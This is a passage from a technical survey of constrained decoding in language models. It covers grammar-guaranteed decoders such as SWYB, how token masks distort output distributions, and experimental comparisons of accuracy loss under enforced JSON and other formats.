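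**A limit for any context-free grammar.** Collura and colleagues extend the idea to all context-free grammars with a decoder called SWYB. Because the parser's stack can grow without limit, SWYB precomputes distances only for stacks up to a chosen height. At each step, it considers the model's most probable tokens and tokens that the parser proposes. It discards any candidate whose distance is greater than the number of tokens left, then continues with the best few by beam search.

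Their theorem guarantees that every reply SWYB returns is valid, and that SWYB returns at least one reply if the calculated distance at the start is within the limit. The proof of the second guarantee shows by induction that, after each token, at least one partial reply in the search is either finished or has a distance no greater than the number of tokens left. This holds because the parser's proposals always include the first token of a known ending, even if the model gives it a very low probability. GPT-2 reached its dead ends because its decoder had no such proposals.

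If the calculated distance at the start exceeds the limit, SWYB reports that it can't guarantee a reply. A short enough reply may still exist, because the calculation ignores texts that need a taller stack and can overestimate the distance. The induction also needs the distance to fall when the model has written only part of a keyword, such as the first of two tokens that spell SELECT. The formal definition gives distances only between whole symbols, so the proof depends on the software counting the rest of the keyword correctly.

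In tests with three models and a limit of 120 tokens, all of SWYB's replies were valid in JSON, SQL and a notation for drone missions. The other engines produced 88% to 96% valid records for JSON. Precomputation took 0.3 seconds on average for JSON, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries.

The guarantee alone didn't improve the content. Without constraints, 53.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's SQL queries returned the right result. With SWYB and no beam search, this fell to 22.1%, because the software replaced any of the model's choices that broke the grammar with a token proposed by the parser. When SWYB used beam search with four partial replies and no other scoring help, it was 60.4%.

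### Whether a larger limit is enough

Collura and colleagues conclude that the simpler remedy of keeping the ordinary mask and raising the token limit doesn't solve the problem. They tested it on 100 JSON tasks, with limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. They say this is because the mask has no signal for when to stop opening new objects and start closing them.

Their figures only partly support this explanation. With SynCode and Llama 3.1 8B, the share of valid JSON rose from 88% at 120 tokens to 100% at 512, so the larger limit was enough to fix the syntax. But the share of records that fit the requested schema rose only from 79% to 83% and then stayed there. The other 17% were complete, valid records, so the grammar SynCode enforced can't have included the schema. SWYB used a separate grammar for each schema, which guarantees the right fields as well as the right syntax.

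Some replies in these tests still appear not to have stopped on their own. SynCode's average time per record with Llama 3.1 8B was 13 seconds at a limit of 512 tokens, 27 at 1,024, 56 at 2,048 and 114 at 4,096. The time roughly doubled with the limit, which suggests that many replies ran all the way to it. Since all of them were valid JSON, the model probably finished the record and then kept adding text that JSON allows there, such as spaces, instead of choosing the end token or nesting endlessly. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average was 1.6 seconds at every limit.

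### Distances for rules about meaning

For a grammar, the distance is easy to calculate or overestimate. For the rules that type checkers and solvers enforce, it can be undecidable whether an ending even exists, but a limit on the reply's length makes the question decidable. In the earlier example, the reply had to consist of three whole numbers whose cubes add to 42. If it can have at most 60 tokens, there are finitely many possible replies, and a program could in principle check them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁸² possible replies, which is too many to check in practice.

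A monitor can often use an overestimate of the number of tokens needed to finish. In a TypeScript function that must return true or false, the model can usually finish with `return true;` and the closing brackets. A monitor could count the tokens in this ending and forbid anything that leaves too few tokens to write it. The function would compile and stay within the token limit, but it would return true whatever its input.

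## What forced formats cost in accuracy

Constraints can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. A mask can change which answer the model gives, a format can leave the model no room to reason, and a grammar can make it split words into unfamiliar tokens. Some of the accuracy loss doesn't come from masks, because asking for JSON in the prompt can itself change a model's answer.

### How a mask can reverse an answer

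Suppose a survey form accepts only the replies "I agree" and "No". The first word of the model's reply is "I" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1. After "I", the model nearly always writes something like "don't think so", and it writes "agree" with probability only 0.01.

| Reply | No mask | Mask | No mask, discarding invalid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| I agree | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
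| No | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| Anything else | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

The mask allows "I" because "I agree" is valid, and then blocks every continuation except "agree". As a result, 90% of the forms contain "I agree", although without the mask the model writes "No" about 11 times as often as "I agree". Greedy decoding with the mask always produces "I agree".

The last column shows the model's distribution *given* that the reply is valid. The mask produces a different distribution because it rescales probabilities at each step. If Z is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at one step, the mask divides the probability of each permitted token by Z, so a reply with probability P ends up with P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …). For "I agree", this is 0.009 / (1 × 0.01) = 0.9. Discarding invalid replies gives the distribution in the last column, because it divides the probability of every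 valid reply by the same number, 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109, and so preserves their proportions. The mask therefore favours replies that pass through steps where the model gave most of its probability to forbidden tokens.

A mask checks whether a valid continuation exists, not how probable it is. To sample valid texts in proportion to the model's probabilities, the software would need the total probability of all valid continuations of each prefix. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes exact sampling of this kind as intractable. Collura and colleagues cite a proof that finding the single most probable valid text is also NP-hard, even for simple constraints.

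Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking an answer never lowers the probability of the correct one, as long as the mask permits it. This follows from the formula above because Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make P smaller. In the survey example, "No" keeps its 10%. But this comparison counts every invalid reply as wrong. If all the invalid replies mean no, a person reading the unmasked replies would find the right answer in 99% of them. Whether the mask lowers accuracy therefore depends on how the invalid replies would have been handled without it.

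The distortion is small when Z is close to 1 at every step, as it is when the model would probably follow the format without a mask. This is a good reason to describe the format in the prompt as well as enforce it. Lee and colleagues found that masking without describing the format in the prompt produced incoherent text.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a mask that conflicted with the prompt. They prompted the model to label a film review "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask permitted only ten other words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Critical". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy was 94.8% when the mask permitted the requested labels and 85.8% when it permitted only the alternatives. Some of this loss may come from the words themselves, since a favourable review can also be critical.

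### No room to reason

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. It can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results in a chain of thought. Lee and colleagues cite a proof from the 2025 paper by Banerjee and others that introduced the CRANE decoder. The proof shows that a model restricted to finitely many outputs, with no reasoning text, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.

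The order of the fields matters for the same reason. In the Last Letter test, the model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "NRDN". Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, ran this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON without fixing its fields. Every reply put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. A mask that forced the reasoning field to come first would have prevented this.

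Even a reasoning field in the right place may not prevent a loss of accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models have trouble fitting partial results into quoted strings and field names, and can end up giving a wrong answer in a valid schema. It predicts that this will matter most for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In an extreme example from Nguyen and colleagues, which used a version of Last Letter with eight names, a mask raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's JSON replies that a program could read from 0.7% to 96.2%, but none of them had the right answer. When the same model reasoned in ordinary text first, it got 23.8% right. Llama 3 8B, a larger model, got only 2.4% right in JSON, so size is not the only factor.

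### Words in unfamiliar pieces

The mismatch between tokens and grammar symbols, which Park and colleagues built their engine to handle, may also affect accuracy. Suppose a vocabulary has a single token for " Paris" with a leading space, but none for "Paris" without it. If the grammar requires the city's name to come straight after a quotation mark, the model has to write it as two tokens, "Par" and "is". It may rarely have seen this split in training, so its probabilities for what comes next may be less reliable.

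An engine that forbids valid tokens makes this worse. For example, a model may usually write an opening brace and a quotation mark as one token, but an engine that handles one grammar symbol at a time would force it to use two. None of the experiments described below measures this effect separately, so its size is unclear.

### The dispute over JSON

Tam and colleagues' paper started much of the debate. They compared free text with several ways of getting structured replies, using nine variations of the prompt for each. These are their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

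| Model | Free text | Prompt asks for JSON | Prompt asks for JSON with given fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

None of these results involves a mask, so the losses come from the prompt. The software couldn't parse 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies to these problems, which probably explains most of its drop. Parsing failures can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop, because only 0.13% of its replies failed to parse.

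In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from November 2024, Kurt argues that the comparison with JSON mode was unfair. Kurt works for .txt, which sells access to models whose output follows a customer's schema, so the company has a commercial interest in the question. But anyone can check his main objection against the recorded prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields.

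Kurt also showed how much measured accuracy depends on the method used to find the answer in each reply. Tam and colleagues used a second language model, which gave an accuracy of 57% on one set of recorded replies from Llama 3 8B. On the same replies, a strict text pattern gave 35% and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%.

When Kurt gave Llama 3 8B a clear prompt, masked replies did slightly better than unmasked ones on all three reasoning tasks. On Last Letter, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or six more correct answers out of 150. For two of the tasks, the unmasked prompt also asked for JSON, so the comparison measures the effect of the mask but not of asking for JSON.

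Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, changed the unmasked prompts to ask for ordinary text and got similar results for Llama 3 8B. He then ran the same tasks on GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Examples in prompt | Free text | JSON enforced by a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| GSM8K | 3 | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Last Letter | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Last Letter | 3 | 92.0% | 93.3% |
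| Shuffled Objects | 0 | 95.1% | 89.8% |
| Shuffled Objects | 3 | 92.7% | 65.9% |

In Shuffled Objects, the model has to track who holds what after a series of swaps. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini also did badly in JSON mode (62.6%) and when answering through a function call (69.5%). So the loss doesn't seem to depend on how strictly the service enforced the format, which again suggests that the request for JSON was the main problem.

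### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two effects. They compared free text, a prompt that asks for a format, and the same prompt with a mask. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They counted an answer as correct even if the reply broke the format. These are the averages for six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters:

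| | Replies in the right format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Same prompt, with a mask | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also found that the prompt or the mask significantly changed accuracy in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format. The prompt had a significant effect in 36 of those, and only the mask did in the other 3.

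Models may lose accuracy partly because they reason less when they write in a format. In about 110,000 pairs of replies, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed a lot, with or without a mask.

The mask did more damage in some cases than the averages suggest. For Qwen3-8B on maths in JSON, accuracy fell by 9.1 points with the prompt alone and by 15.6 with the mask. The worst case was GPT-5.4 nano on maths in XML, which lost 2.7 points without the mask and 59.4 with it. The model stopped calculating and filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The mask permitted this because the text fitted the grammar. In JSON the same model lost no accuracy, and Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained it on enforced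 JSON but not on other enforced formats.

Two other closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 1.6 and 4.3 points higher on average with enforced JSON than with free text, so enforcing a format doesn't always lower accuracy. But Lee and colleagues tested only four closed models, none of them a flagship, so their results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

Nguyen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about masks. Across eleven open models, with the same prompt and the same requested format, masked replies were at least as accurate as unmasked ones. Much of the difference comes from the scoring, which counts a correct answer as wrong if the reply breaks the format, even if the only mistake is wrapping the JSON in a Markdown code block. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one, because a program could read only 0.2%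 of the unmasked replies. The mask didn't make the model better at maths, since it scored 82.9% without one when it reasoned in ordinary text and gave only the answer in JSON.

The right scoring depends on the application. If a person or a flexible program reads the replies, the mask lowers accuracy a little on average. If a program rejects everything outside the format, the mask probably raises accuracy a lot, since only 55.7% of unmasked replies in Lee and colleagues' experiment had the right format.

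### Rules that improve answers

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between masks that enforce only a format and masks that also use what is known about the answer. In the Last Letter task, the answer for four names always has four letters. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then wrote its answer in JSON, a mask for the JSON format alone left its accuracy at 53.6%. Requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%.

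In one case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". The stricter mask prevented this copying mistake. The model couldn't close the quotation marks after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa". Models that made fewer such mistakes gained less accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, went from 94.7% to 95.7%.

A rule like this also has to allow the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues restricted GSM8K answers to non-negative whole numbers. If a problem's answer were 2.5, the mask would block it, and the assumption behind their proof would fail.

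Classification tasks benefit similarly, because the list of permitted answers is short and known. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode was competitive with free text on such tasks and sometimes better. For example, it clearly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

A format can also make a model reason when it otherwise wouldn't. On logic puzzles, 16% of Olmo 3.1 32B's free-text replies were guesses without reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented this. But forcing a particular way of reasoning is less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues made models start with "Let's think step by step", which generally helped on maths but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6 points.

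### Reasoning first, then constraining the answer

The simplest remedy is to let the model answer in ordinary text and then ask it to rewrite the answer in the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly worsened it in 2. For Qwen3-8B, the average accuracy loss on maths shrank from 8 points to 1, and an 11-point loss on logic puzzles became a 1-point gain. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer.

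Models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying can do the same in one call. The scratchpad significantly improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, but worsened them in 11. It helped little with writing. Asking Qwen3-8B for LaTeX lowered a judge's score for its writing by 13.7 points without the scratchpad and by 11.9 points with it. Writing first and converting to LaTeX afterwards reduced the loss to 6.1 points without the scratchpad and 4.1 with it.

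Another option is to switch the mask on partway through a reply, as CRANE does when it alternates between free and constrained text. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by some of the same researchers as Nguyen and colleagues' paper, presents a method called In-Writing, in which the model reasons freely until a trigger token starts the constrained answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the trigger is the end token, so the software makes the model write the JSON answer when it would otherwise stop. A limit on the reasoning forces the switch if the model never produces that token.

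This adds only 5 to 20 tokens per reply. The table compares it with putting the reasoning inside the JSON, for the four-name version of Last Letter. Both methods use a mask that requires four letters:

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% |
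| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

The difference is largest for the models that do worst in JSON and nearly disappears for the strongest one.

Letting the model reason first should also reduce the distortion from the mask. If the model in the survey example first writes "I don't think so, so the answer on the form is", it will probably give "No" nearly all the probability. Z is then close to 1, so the mask changes almost nothing.

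### Sampling without the distortion

When the model can't reason first, the software can try to sample from the model's distribution conditioned on the reply being valid. The simplest way is to generate whole replies without a mask and discard the invalid ones. In the survey example, this takes about nine replies on average (1 / 0.109) and gives "No" its correct share of 92%. If every prompt had the 55.7% validity rate that Lee and colleagues measured without masks, it would take about two. For a strict rule that the model satisfies once in 10,000 replies, it would take 10,000.

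**Grammar-aligned decoding**, which Park, D'Antoni and others introduced in an earlier paper in 2024, learns from previous attempts. The first time the decoder writes "I", it calculates that the permitted continuations have a total probability of only 0.01. It then lowers the weight of "I" from 0.9 to 0.009, so the next reply is "No" with probability 92%. The decoder has to sample repeatedly for each prompt, because what it learns about one prompt doesn't apply to another. In long replies most prefixes are new, so it has little to learn from.

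**Sequential Monte Carlo** generates many partial replies at once, each with a mask, and multiplies each one's weight by Z at every step. In the survey example, the weight of a partial reply that begins with "I" falls to 0.01, while the weight of "No" stays at 1. The software then draws the final reply in proportion to the weights. While generating longer replies, it also replaces low-weight partial replies with copies of high-weight ones.

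The probability of "No" depends on the number of partial replies. With one, the method is the same as an ordinary mask, and the probability is 10%. With 10, it is only 61%, because in about a third of runs none of the 10 begins with "No". With 50, it is 90%, but this takes about 50 times as much computation as using one.

Adaptive weighted rejection sampling reduces the computation needed for checking. Calculating Z exactly requires a mask for the whole vocabulary, which is fast to compute for most grammars but slow with a type checker or a solver. This method instead draws and checks one token at a time, as Mündler and colleagues' type checker does, and uses the draws to estimate Z, which sequential Monte Carlo needs for its weights.

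All these samplers correct only the distortion from the mask. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, even a perfect sampler would have recovered at most about 1.6 of the 5.8 points that the open models lost on average. Lee and colleagues did not run the samplers, and they warn against applying their result to code or function calls, where a constraint affects whether the answer is correct as well as how it looks. The samplers are most likely to be worth using when the rule forbids most of what the model would otherwise write, as in the survey example.
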